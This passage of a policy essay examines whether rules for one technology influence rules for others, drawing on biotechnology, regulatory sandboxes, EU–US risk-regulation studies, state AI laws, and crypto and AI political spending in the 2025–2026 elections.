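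The 1986 policy avoided a new statute, but applying existing laws to engineered organisms took some ingenuity. The Department of Agriculture relied on its power over plant pests, so its 1987 rules covered an engineered plant if the developer had used DNA from a listed pest. Many developers did, because the usual way to insert a gene used a bacterium that causes plant tumours. A harmless crop could therefore need a permit because of how it was made, which the policy was meant to avoid. In 2016 the department concluded that the rules did not cover a mushroom edited with CRISPR to resist browning, because it contained no pest DNA.

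Later White House policies closely resembled the 1986 biotechnology framework. In 2011 the science office and two other White House offices told agencies to regulate nanomaterials under existing law, based on evidence of risk, and suggested that a material's properties might matter more than its size alone. In 2016 a report on AI from the science office recommended starting with the rules that already governed a product, such as a car or an aircraft, and adapting them where AI changed the risk. The same office had written the 1986 framework. But American administrations generally prefer existing agencies to new ones, which could explain all three policies, so the resemblance doesn't show that officials in 2011 or 2016 took their approach from biotechnology. The 2023 fusion decision was likewise based on the hazards of the machines, and the commissioners could have reached it without a biotechnology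 policy.

### Regulatory sandboxes

The regulatory sandbox is a much clearer case of copying. It lets a company test a product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority proposed the idea in 2015 and opened its sandbox the next year. It accepted 24 of the 69 firms that applied in the first round. A firm might receive a restricted licence, a waiver of a rule, or a letter promising no enforcement action if it kept to the agreed plan. In return, it had to limit the test and show how it would protect customers.

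Other regulators adopted both the sandbox and its name. By late 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 sandboxes for financial technology in 57 countries, and British regulators had opened others for energy and data protection. The EU's financial supervisors compared the national schemes in 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The act became law in 2024 and requires every member country to have at least one AI sandbox, originally by August 2026. A company that follows the agreed plan and the supervisor's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the act for what it does in the sandbox, but it must still pay for any damage it causes.

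American versions put more weight on waiving rules. Since 2024, Utah's AI office has been able to make agreements with individual companies that give them temporary relief from state rules. A 2025 Texas law allows tests of up to three years. In September 2025, Cruz introduced the sandbox bill he had promised in May. It would let AI companies apply to the White House science office for two-year waivers from federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total.

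Banking and AI have little technology in common, so this borrowing meets a harder standard for precedent, that a policy spreads between unrelated fields. But the sandbox's effect depends on the law around it. In Europe, it softens a strict new statute and may have made that statute easier to accept. Cruz's bill would create a sandbox without any new AI rules, and its trials could run for ten years, which makes them hard to distinguish from exemptions.

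### Relying on general law

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that inherited rules, such as the general law on fraud and negligence, are usually enough to govern a new technology, since fraud law still applies when someone uses a machine to commit fraud. He finds that people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate, as they did with the printing press, elevators, comic books and video games. He thinks courts can deal with AI problems such as deepfakes, false statements by chatbots and injuries caused by AI systems by extending familiar principles case by case.

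Much of Dickinson's argument concerns the failings of legislatures. Lawmakers cannot know how a technology will develop, so they write rules before the problems are clear. Large companies have the most reason to influence the details, and the money to do it, so rules aimed at them may protect them from smaller rivals. Officials may selectively enforce a law written for one technology. Agencies find the rules slow and legally risky to update, a problem lawyers call ossification. Dickinson accepts that new legislation is sometimes sensible but thinks it should be "rare, modest, and general".

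This reasoning supports the Coordinated Framework better than it supports a moratorium, which is a special law for one technology. Thierer also relies on general law, and told Congress that states could still pass rules that treated all technologies alike. But someone would have to decide which state laws were general enough to stay in force, and companies could challenge each one in court.

Under general law, courts mostly act after an injury, when somebody can identify who caused it. This works tolerably for defamation but badly for a catastrophe. Governments can also intervene aggressively without a special law. In a 2026 commentary on the Great American AI Act, the research institute LawAI described a heavy-handed government action against an AI company. Officials had apparently been surprised by events and improvised with powers not designed for frontier AI, and they gave the company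 no due process. LawAI called for legislation to prevent a repeat.

Critics of early exemptions add that exemptions, like rules, can become hard to change. Companies build their products and prices around the absence of a rule, and a growing industry acquires the money and allies to oppose one. The spaceflight law is good evidence for this. In October 2014 a Virgin Galactic spacecraft broke up during a test flight, killing one of its pilots. About a year later Congress extended the learning period by eight years. In 2023 researchers at RAND recommended letting it expire, but Congress extended it again. Supporters can fairly reply that few people had flown and that the agency still had little experience to base rules on, but as long as the business stays small, they can keep citing low numbers as a reason to wait.

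An exemption from collecting sales tax passed from mail-order companies to online retailers. In 1967 the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a mail-order company collect its sales tax unless the company had a physical presence there, such as a shop or sales staff. The court kept the rule in 1992, partly because a sizable industry had come to rely on it. The rule later applied to online retailers, and for years many of them sold goods without collecting the tax that local shops had to charge. Without the mail-order rule, online retailers would probably have had to collect the tax from the start, so this case meets the highest grade of evidence, although the two industries are closely related.

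Congress could have ended the exemption at any time. The Senate passed a bill to do so in 2013, but the House never voted on it. The court overturned the rule in 2018, a year after Amazon, the largest online retailer, began collecting sales tax on its own goods in every state that charged one.

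## What do comparisons across many technologies show?

Case histories tend to overstate how often rules spread, because people write about the links that formed. Lawyers and economists have studied at length how online retailers inherited a tax exemption from mail-order companies, but hardly anyone writes about tax rules that never reached another industry. Twenty technologies make 190 pairs, so a historian who documents ten clear cases of influence leaves the other 180 unexamined. People usually notice that a link failed to form only if somebody had predicted it, as Ryan Calo did when he expected drones to modernise American privacy law.

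Even where strict rules on one technology follow strict rules on another, both may have a common cause, so the sequence can wrongly suggest that the earlier rules set a precedent.

### Two technologies and one public mood

Suppose that 100 governments each decide whether to restrict delivery robots, and later whether to restrict lab-grown meat. In half of the countries the public is wary of new technology, and the government restricts any given one with a probability of 80 percent. In the other half the public is relaxed, and the probability is 20 percent. No government considers its decision on robots when it decides on meat. On average, this many of them would restrict meat:

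| Public mood | Countries that restricted robots | Countries that allowed robots |
|---|---|---|
| Wary | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Relaxed | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All countries | 34 of 50 (68%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

The two rows above the bottom one show that the robot decision made no difference to whether a country restricted meat. The bottom row alone would suggest that restricting robots doubles the chance of restricting meat. A historian would be even more likely to infer an influence that wasn't there, because they would naturally study the 34 countries that restricted both, and some ministers in those countries would probably have mentioned robots in speeches about meat.

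To separate the effect of precedent from that of public mood, researchers need to compare places with the same mood but different earlier decisions. If the rules on robots affected the rules on meat, wary countries that restricted robots would restrict meat more often than wary countries that did not. Since nobody can measure mood exactly, the best cases are those in which something close to chance, such as a handful of votes, determined the first decision. Austria's nuclear referendum was that close, and three months later voters in neighbouring Switzerland narrowly rejected an initiative against nuclear power. The Swiss still voted in 2005 for a moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, so a country could restrict such crops without first turning down nuclear power.

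The first technology may also change the public mood. If an accident with a delivery robot made people wary, and they then demanded limits on lab-grown meat, the robot would have affected the response to the meat. Comparing only countries that were equally wary after the accident would hide this effect, so researchers need to know how wary people were before it.

### A random sample of risks

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, dealt with the selection problem by drawing their cases at random. They collected every risk they could find on published lists, mostly from academic studies of how people perceive danger, which gave them 11,992 entries from 252 sources. After they removed risks specific to other parts of the world and merged the duplicates, they had 2,878 risks, from which they drew 100. The sample covered 17 of their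 18 categories, including transport, toxic substances, medical treatment, recreation and war.

Two researchers then judged, for every risk and every year from 1970 to 2004, whether American or European rules were stricter. A year scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers couldn't tell. A side that regulated first counted as stricter until the other caught up. If American rules on a risk were stricter for the first 15 years and European rules for the last 20, that risk's average score would be (20 − 15)/35, or about +0.14. The researchers worked separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They also rated their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 3, and the team used these ratings to calculate a second set of scores that gave less weight to doubtful judgements.

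Over all risks and years, the weighted score averaged 0.04 and the unweighted score −0.02, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but between the first five years and the last five, the weighted score rose by only 0.06 and the unweighted score by 0.12. The same change would occur if three to six risks in 100 switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones and the rest stayed the same.

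Trends in relative strictness varied widely between risks. Europe and the United States were equally strict throughout on 33 of the 100 risks, though 12 of those counted as equal only because the researchers found no information. Europe was always stricter on 11 and the United States on 9, while 12 went back and forth or followed another complicated pattern. Of the remaining 35, 21 shifted towards Europe being stricter and 14 towards the United States being stricter. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten.

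If strictness spread easily from one subject to another, a government that became strict about some risks would soon have become strict about many more, and most of those 35 risks would have moved the same way. They did so only weakly. This counts against both precedent and a shared public mood, which would also have made the risks move together, as in the robot example. A strong pattern would have been less informative because either explanation could have produced it. Neither seems to have pushed European regulation as a whole far from American regulation.

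But these scores are relative, so they would not have changed if both sides had become stricter about everything in the 1970s, when environmental law expanded in America and Europe. The sample also provides little evidence about spillover between closely related technologies, because its 100 risks were drawn from such a wide field that few are closely related. Many entries on the full list, such as police work, were not technologies. The team compared rules as written, without checking how governments enforced them. They could also find old American rules more easily than old European ones, which may have exaggerated America's early strictness and therefore the later shift towards Europe.

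### Mad cow disease and European strictness

The political scientist David Vogel sees a much clearer pattern in the same decades. In *The politics of risk regulation in Europe and the United States* (2003), he argued that American rules on health, safety and the environment were often stricter than European rules until the mid-1980s, and that European rules increasingly overtook them after that. He expanded the argument into a book, *The Politics of Precaution* (2012). In a summary for The Regulatory Review, he dated the shift to around 1990 and wrote that regulatory leadership had "palpably passed from Washington to Brussels".

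Vogel thinks a series of scandals made Europeans distrust their regulators. Until 1996, British officials denied that mad cow disease endangered people. That year, the government announced ten human cases of a fatal brain disease probably related to it. In France, haemophiliacs received blood contaminated with HIV, and the government did not severely restrict asbestos until nearly two decades after the United States began to act. French ministers then accepted almost every recommendation of a new food safety agency because they feared being blamed again. Lofstedt (2004) also considered scandals the main reason for Europeans' falling trust in regulators, although he cited a paper he had written with Vogel.

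If Vogel is right, alarm about cattle feed and blood led to stricter rules on unrelated technologies. This differs somewhat from one rule setting a precedent for another, because later officials treated a failure to regulate as a warning. If the British government had acted sooner on mad cow disease, companies might have found it easier to sell genetically modified food.

The dates fit only part of this argument. Some of the strict European measures Vogel lists came before the crisis of 1996: a ban on beef hormones in 1985, a moratorium on milk hormones in 1989, rules on modified crops in 1990 and a ban on leg-hold traps in 1991. He also mentions earlier alarms, such as dead seals in the North Sea and contaminated drinking water in Cornwall, but they came at the end of the 1980s, too late to explain the beef hormone ban. The halt to new GMO approvals, which began in 1998, fits the argument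 much better. Vogel's other explanations include the growing powers of the EU and the greater influence of environmentalists in Britain and France. These could have made rules stricter on many products without any one rule affecting another.

Several members of Hammitt's team responded to Vogel in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013). They objected that he had picked prominent cases without knowing whether they were typical. In the team's sample of 100 risks, only five had shifted from stricter regulation in America to stricter regulation in Europe. Vogel replied that his claim concerned important risks caused by business. Wiener and colleagues went back to the sample, judged that business had caused at least 80 of the risks, and found the same five reversals among those. They also noted that tobacco and fine-particle air pollution, two of the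 deadliest risks in either book, had come under stricter rules in America since 1990.

Even mad cow disease is a doubtful example of European strictness. By Vogel's own account, the United States kept British beef out after the EU had readmitted it, and turned away blood donors who had spent six months in Britain, which no European country did. Vogel attributed America's loss of leadership partly to stricter analysis of the case for new rules, which Wiener and colleagues also disputed. The United States had required cost-benefit analysis for at least a decade before 1990, and the EU introduced a similar requirement in 2001.

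Wiener and colleagues have the better method, but they hold Vogel to too high a standard. He claimed that relative strictness had shifted, with complete reversals only in some cases. It is therefore fairer to count shifts in their data. Europe became stricter relative to the United States on 21 risks, and the reverse happened on 14. This gives him some support but falls far short of the broad change he described. He may still be right about the largest rules, since the sample weighted every risk equally. The data also end in 2004, two years before the EU adopted its main law on chemicals.

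### Does alarm spread from one technology to another?

Vogel's argument depends on people who are frightened by one product becoming wary of others. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, sets out the best-known theory of how this might happen, which was meant to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes have enormous consequences. News of an accident passes through scientists, reporters, campaigners, officials and friends. Each of them selects part of the message, interprets it according to their own values, and passes on a version that may be more or less alarming than the one they received. People then act on what they have heard, for example by protesting or refusing to buy something, and the effects spread from the victims to the company, its industry and eventually other technologies.

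Their main example was the Three Mile Island accident. The radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident led to stricter rules for the whole nuclear industry and greater public opposition to it. They thought the accident "may even have increased public concerns" about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

This was a conjecture, and the 1988 article's lead author put it no more strongly in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012), which says that ripple effects "may even affect unrelated technologies", especially after events that people dread or don't understand. The theory also allows for the opposite effect, in which people pay little attention to serious dangers such as indoor radon or driving without a seat belt. The theory is testable only if it predicts which of the two will happen, and the 1988 article left that to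 later research.

An early test, *Social amplification of risk*, examined 128 hazard events, most of them from the previous ten years. It found that amplification substantially shaped the events' social and economic impacts, and that the degree of amplification seemed to depend on the kind of risk. This is good evidence that accidents have ripple effects, but not that those effects reach unrelated technologies.

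Surveys suggest that alarm about one product can spread to others that people already associate with it. Vogel reports that the share of people strongly opposed to genetically modified food rose from 29 to 40 percent between 1996 and 1998, which he links to mad cow disease, particularly in Britain. But Monsanto was introducing its modified soybeans in Europe at the time, and some people would have objected to them even without the mad cow scandal. Opposition was much weaker in the United States, which had the soybeans but not the scandal, though American farmers and seed companies also had a large stake in the crops.

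Alarm seems to have spread less to technologies unconnected with food. From 1991, European surveys regularly asked people whether various technologies would improve their way of life. Optimism about biotechnology fell during the 1990s, while optimism about computers and solar energy stayed high. If the food scandals had turned Europeans against new technology in general, optimism about all three should have fallen.

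The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 may have made Germans more cautious in general. The economist Jan Goebel and colleagues used large household surveys to study opinion in Germany, Switzerland and Britain before and after the accident. Afterwards, more Germans described themselves as very averse to risk, and more of them worried about the environment, though the worry eased after their government decided to close the country's reactors. Such caution could affect other technologies, but the study didn't measure opinion about GMOs or any other specific product.

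Alarm may not be the usual reason for new rules. An informal comparison of news coverage, internet searches and regulation for AI and nuclear energy from 2015 to 2025 found that regulatory events concerning AI rose from 0.15 a month to one a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. News coverage of AI was unusually favourable in that period. Public interest also predicted favourable coverage, but not the reverse. The statistical tests could not show whether attention led to the rules or everything was rising at once. The comparison also did not test whether rules on one technology affected rules on the other. By 2025, US states were passing AI laws while the president was telling the nuclear regulator to loosen its standards, a divergence that a single national mood can hardly explain.

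### Privacy laws and AI laws in the American states

American states make it easier to separate the effect of precedent from that of public mood, because they share a national news media and a constitution but pass their own laws. Colorado, Utah and Texas adopted general privacy laws between 2021 and 2023, and then AI laws in 2024 or 2025. In each state, the same legislator sponsored both laws: Robert Rodriguez in Colorado, Kirk Cullimore in Utah and Giovanni Capriglione in Texas. Writing a privacy law may have given them the contacts and confidence to take on AI, but they may also just have been interested in technology.

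A state that passes a privacy law won't necessarily pass an AI law. By the end of 2025, most states with general privacy laws had not passed a broad law on AI. Virginia was one of the first states with a privacy law, but when its legislature approved an AI bill in 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.

States also differ in how readily they adopt new policies of any kind. In 1969 the political scientist Jack Walker ranked them by how early they had adopted 88 programmes, in fields from welfare to highways. New York, Massachusetts and California ranked highest and Mississippi ranked last. Larger and wealthier states tended to act first. We would therefore expect some states to pass an early privacy law and then an early AI law even if the first had no influence on the second. A convincing study would compare states with similar politics and records of adopting new policies that happened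 to decide differently on privacy.

Colorado and Washington are a fairly close comparison. Democrats controlled both state governments in 2021, when Colorado passed its privacy law. Washington's privacy bill passed the state senate almost unanimously that year but died in the house. Colorado passed its AI law in 2024, and by the end of 2025 Washington had not passed a comparable one. We would expect this if privacy laws set a precedent for AI laws, but it is only one pair of states. Washington had also passed a law on government use of facial recognition, a form of AI, in 2020, so it evidently didn't need a general privacy law before it could regulate a form of AI.

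### The same technology in different countries

Rules and alarm can also spread between countries, and the spread of rules is well documented. The United States required environmental impact assessments in 1969, and the EU followed in 1985. European governments used the American car-emission standards of 1983 as a reference point for their own. More recently, according to Vogel, California and other states have modelled many of their rules on European ones. Copying is easier in these cases because officials in another country face much the same problem and can adopt the solution with few changes. These cases are therefore poor evidence that rules spread between technologies, such as from cars to crops.

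O’Brien-Udry and Pratt (2024), in *Innovation and Interdependence*, used the case of gene editing to study two other links between countries. The first is that researchers can move to places with weaker rules. Using data on where gene scientists worked, they found that moves to countries with weaker gene-editing rules accelerated markedly after CRISPR was introduced in 2012. A strict rule may therefore shift some research abroad, and governments that want to keep their scientists may feel pressure to relax it.

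The second link is public backlash. In their account, support for gene therapy fell sharply in 1999 after Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in an American trial. To test whether such a reaction could cross borders, they ran a survey experiment in which Americans read about a fictional controversy over the birth of genetically altered babies, set either in the United States or abroad. The story reduced support for gene-editing research in both cases.

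An experiment like this largely avoids the common-cause problem because the researchers decide who reads which story, so the groups should not differ in mood beforehand. But the effect of an imaginary story may fade quickly, and lower support for research does not necessarily lead to a new law. The experiment also measured attitudes to gene editing alone. Researchers could use the same method to test spillover between technologies by describing a gene-editing scandal to some people and then asking everyone about brain implants or AI.

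## Do advocates and opponents of different technologies join forces?

A company or campaign group that has fought over the rules for one technology keeps its donors, strategists and political contacts afterwards. If it can use them to help another industry or cause, the politics of one technology could affect the rules on another without lawmakers copying the earlier rules. The size of this effect depends on how industries gain political power.

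### Racing a growing industry

In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes how a new industry may become strong enough to block a rule before officials know which rule they want. Officials can't write good rules until they know what harm a technology does, and they mostly find out by watching people use it. They learn faster when more people use it, but wider use also makes the industry bigger and gives it more influence over elected politicians. If officials need five years of experience to find the right rule, for example, and companies can block any bill after four, the right rule will not pass. Officials could act sooner, but they would have to guess which rule is right.

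In this account, an industry's influence depends on how many votes it and its suppliers can deliver, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has, and whether its votes are in places that decide elections. A very valuable company can still be weak on the other three factors. Early companies may also use their influence to win technical standards that favour their own designs, which pushes later companies to imitate those designs whether or not they are the best.

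Callander suggests two remedies. The legislature could give an independent agency authority over AI before the industry grows, since legislators would find it hard to overrule the agency later. Or it could keep the companies with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public goodwill. Ideally, AI companies would be politically divided, and officials would learn about the technology from rivals lobbying against each other. The chapter doesn't test any of this. Its evidence that industries can gain power quickly is a footnote about the crypto industry, which was the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

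A young industry that reused another industry's organisation would gain political influence sooner, because it would have money and experienced staff before it had many employees or customers. But it could not easily borrow public sympathy or the votes of the other industry's workers.

### From Fairshake to Leading the Future

Crypto companies built Fairshake, a network of super PACs that AI investors later copied. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake spent $131 million on 71 congressional races in the 2024 elections, according to Duong (2026), a researcher at the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform. It supported candidates who favoured crypto and attacked those who didn't, whatever their party. In August 2024, the consumer group Public Citizen (2024) warned that crypto's spending was "likely to set a precedent"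 for other corporations.

A year later AI investors launched Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state AI laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile on a website that tracks technology companies' election spending, calls it "explicitly modeled" on Fairshake. Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman and strategist, helps lead Leading the Future. Both networks have a separate arm for each party and advertise mostly on subjects other than the technologies they promote. For example, Leading the Future attacked a candidate in New York over the software company Palantir's work for the immigration authorities, even though one of Palantir's founders supported the network.

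The two networks also share a large donor, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in crypto and AI. The firm gave $50 million of the roughly $81 million that Leading the Future's super PACs raised, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. According to NOTUS (2026), the network reported a larger total, $125 million in the second half of 2025 alone, but that included affiliated non-profits. Claypool (2026) wrote in *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* that Andreessen Horowitz had apparently shifted its priorities from crypto to AI. Duong counted $74 million from the firm and its founders to the main crypto and AI funds combined, which suggests that they were still giving to both.

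Fairshake's method has also spread beyond emerging technology. Claypool found that two online betting companies, FanDuel and DraftKings, gave $39 million to a similar fund of their own. Any industry with enough money can hire strategists and run advertisements in primaries, so the similarity between the crypto and AI funds does not by itself show an alliance. Their shared donor and strategist are better evidence.

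### The 2026 elections

Leading the Future made its largest attack in a June 2026 Democratic primary in New York City, spending more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026).

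The AI funds mostly avoided close contests after that. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In the largest exception, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline," defeated her.

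Crypto did little better with more money. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, but most of those candidates had been expected to win. The writer Molly White calculated that it backed the winner in 10 of the 18 competitive races and that about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost (White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Its worst defeat was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat even though crypto funds had helped to remove him from the Senate in 2024 and then spent $64 million to keep him from returning.

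These results are weaker evidence about AI and crypto than the two industries' opponents would like. Democrats won almost everywhere, so most Republicans in close races would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records in favour of rapid AI development. To judge whether those records hurt them, we would need to know how many of the Republicans who won had similar ones. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named other subjects, such as corruption and the cost of living.

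The AI industry was also split, much as Callander had hoped. Anthropic (2026) said it had given $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it was spent on influencing elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First network. By June the non-profit had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Smaller funds backed the same side, and one of them, Tomorrow Together, won all six races it entered. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counted $44.4 million of election spending by groups that want stronger AI rules or are hostile to the industry, against $27.9 million by those that want lighter ones. Totals differ between trackers, but supporters of light regulation clearly faced substantial opposing spending,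 whereas Fairshake had faced almost none in 2024.

### Shared staff and separate laws

Crypto's influence over Congress did not transfer to AI in the summer of 2025, even though an investor in both was lobbying the same senators. On 17 June the Senate passed the stablecoin bill that the crypto industry wanted, by 68 votes to 30. Two weeks later it rejected the moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the moratorium, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Less than two months after that defeat, Leading the Future opened, its founders having evidently concluded that AI needed its own political fund.

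The crypto and AI industries want different things from Congress. Crypto companies asked for new federal laws that would make their products clearly legal, while Leading the Future wants a federal law mainly to override state ones. Crypto exchanges gain little from overriding Colorado's AI rules, and AI developers don't need a legal definition of a stablecoin.

Crypto money has also gone to the other side of the AI dispute. Chris Larsen paid for a super PAC that supported Bores, the candidate Leading the Future spent most to defeat. Larsen co-founded the crypto company Ripple, which was one of Fairshake's largest donors. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that both the crypto funds and Public First supported the Republican Pete Ricketts in Nebraska's Senate race. Leading the Future and the crypto funds supported some of the same candidates, including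 the New York congressman Ritchie Torres, but Duong found only a handful of such races.

No federal or state rule clearly changed because Leading the Future borrowed Fairshake's methods. New York's law survived the campaign against its co-author, and as of early December 2026 Congress had not overridden state AI laws. The funds may have more influence by deterring legislators from introducing bills. White thinks much of Fairshake's power came from legislators' fear of it, and a legislator who quietly drops an AI bill to avoid an expensive primary leaves no record. Legislators have less reason to be afraid since Brown's victory in Ohio.

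### Investors, reactors and think tanks

Some investors campaign for crypto and AI together. In July 2024, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, published a "Little Tech Agenda", which argued that bad government policy was the greatest threat to start-ups and complained about how the government treated both technologies. They promised to support politicians of either party who agreed. President Trump later made one White House adviser, the investor David Sacks, responsible for both AI and crypto, and on 23 January 2025 he signed separate orders to promote each.

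This was a real political alliance, but its members still argued for each technology separately when seeking a particular law. American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward*, a fact sheet from a start-up lobby, argues from the cost of complying with many state AI laws and never mentions crypto. Its warning that the states would "set a precedent of inconsistent rules" refers to rules on AI.

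Nuclear power has gained more from its alliance with AI. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from an undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner would reopen. The next month, Google and Amazon signed agreements with developers of new reactors. In March 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta joined a pledge to support tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050.

Two months later, President Trump's order to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed AI's need for electricity among its reasons. A second order that day told the Energy Department to approve privately funded reactors on its own land to supply AI data centres there. That order would hardly have taken this form without AI, so it is good evidence that demand from one industry changed the rules for another. But the wider loosening of nuclear rules had already begun. In June 2024, before any of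 these agreements, the Senate voted 88 to 2 for a law to speed up reactor licensing. The technology companies also wanted electricity from any reliable source, and several were buying power from gas plants, so their support for reactors doesn't imply a general dislike of regulation.

Think tanks come closer to defending new technology in general. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute in Virginia, published Marchant's *Lessons for New Technologies*, which argued that regulators, journalists and activists had stigmatised biotechnology, nanotechnology and other new fields that were as safe as older ones. It recommended rejecting the precautionary principle, banning rules that discriminate against products because of how they are made, and setting up a voluntary government programme to certify safety tests.

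Researchers at such institutes move easily between technologies. In 2013 three from Mercatus, Jerry Brito, Eli Dourado and Adam Thierer, urged the Federal Aviation Administration to leave room for commercial drones. Brito co-wrote a guide to Bitcoin for policymakers the same year and went on to run Coin Center, a crypto policy group. Thierer later proposed the "learning period" for AI, a moratorium on state regulation. They argued in each field that governments should let people try new things without asking permission first, but this argument has seldom decided the outcome. Congress had already ordered the aviation agency to make room for drones in 2012, and it later rejected the AI moratorium. The principle that rules should apply to products instead of production methods was already in the American biotechnology policy of 1986.

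### Campaigners who moved between technologies

Opponents have had organisations of this kind for longer. The ETC Group began as Rural Advancement Foundation International, which campaigned about seeds and small farmers. By 2003 it was presenting nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science as a single subject, whose building blocks (bits, atoms, neurons and genes) it abbreviated to BANG. It published a long attack on synthetic biology in 2007 and started an international campaign against geoengineering experiments in 2010. Its main objection to each technology was that a few large companies would control it and poor farmers would be harmed.

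Outside the biodiversity convention, the ETC Group's best chance to stop a project came in 2011. British researchers planned to pump water through a hose to a balloon a kilometre above an airfield in Norfolk, to test equipment that might one day spread reflective particles much higher up. The ETC Group organised an open letter from more than 50 organisations demanding that the government cancel the test. The funders postponed it that autumn, and the researchers abandoned it in May 2012, blaming a patent application by people connected with the project and the lack of rules for such experiments. The protest probably made those problems harder to ignore, but the funders' own review panel had already wanted more public consultation.

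The activist Jeremy Rifkin achieved more in court, within a single field. His Foundation on Economic Trends sued in 1983 to stop the University of California from spraying potato plants with bacteria engineered to protect them from frost. NIH had approved the test, which would have been one of the first deliberate releases of an engineered organism. Rifkin's lawyers argued that NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects, which the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required it to do. A federal judge blocked the test in 1984, and an appeals court upheld that part of the order in 1985. The test took place in 1987.

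The 1985 opinion is one of the few clear examples of a legal precedent carrying over from nuclear power to biotechnology. Judge Skelly Wright began it by recalling his own 1971 opinion for the same court, which had made the Atomic Energy Commission take the environmental law seriously when it licensed reactors. The nuclear case mainly established how strictly the court would read that law. But the law covered every major federal action, so the judges might well have blocked the release of the bacteria even if nobody had built a reactor.

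One of Rifkin's colleagues, the lawyer Andrew Kimbrell, later founded the International Center for Technology Assessment, which took the same approach to other subjects. It led a 1999 petition asking the Environmental Protection Agency to limit greenhouse gases from new cars, which resulted in a Supreme Court victory in 2007. In 2006 it petitioned the Food and Drug Administration for special rules on nanomaterials, which the agency declined to write. The lawyers and the method were much the same, but the Clean Air Act gave them a stronger claim than anything in food and drug law. Rifkin spent much of his later career promoting solar power and digital networks to European governments.

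### Who fights data centres?

Americans voted against the data centre industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, Stan reported. A poll in May had found that seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their community. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs told investors after the election to expect temporary moratoriums that could affect about 45 percent of planned expansion.

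Many of the opponents had campaigned before, usually about land and pollution. Two such groups started with no view about artificial intelligence. Memphis Community Against Pollution grew out of a campaign that helped defeat an oil pipeline in 2021, and later fought the gas turbines powering a data centre for Elon Musk's company xAI. The Piedmont Environmental Council in Virginia helped stop a Disney theme park in 1994, and has spent years opposing data centres near historic battlefields and farmland in the same area.

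The clearest link to another technology is with crypto, because Bitcoin mines, like AI data centres, are large buildings full of computers. In 2018 the city of Plattsburgh, New York, halted new crypto mines for 18 months after residents' electricity bills rose, and in 2022 the state restricted some fossil-fuelled mining. Seneca Lake Guardian, a New York group, fought a power plant that burned gas to mine Bitcoin, and then an AI data centre that another mining company planned beside a neighbouring lake. People who learned to read electricity contracts and noise studies for one dispute could use that knowledge in the next, but their complaints were about the building and would have been much the same whatever the computers were doing.

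National environmental groups have opposed a wider range of technologies. In December 2025, more than 230 organisations, including Friends of the Earth and Food & Water Watch, asked Congress for a moratorium on new data centres. Friends of the Earth has campaigned against nuclear power since it was founded in 1969, and later against genetically modified crops and nanomaterials in sunscreen. It also supports wind and solar power, so even the group with the longest list of targets opposes only some technologies. The letter to Congress also could not explain 40 local results, in places where many voters would not normally support an environmental campaign. High electricity bills and distrust of large companies are simpler explanations.

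### Supporters of technology who want AI rules

Some of the most active supporters of AI rules want looser rules on housing, reactors or medicines, so they aren't simply for or against new technology. Scott Wiener, as a California state senator, wrote several laws that make it easier to build apartments, and also wrote the state's 2025 frontier AI safety law. When he introduced an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, he praised the technology's benefits but said that California should learn from a decade in which new technology had grown unchecked. His argument is close to Callander's worry about waiting too long.

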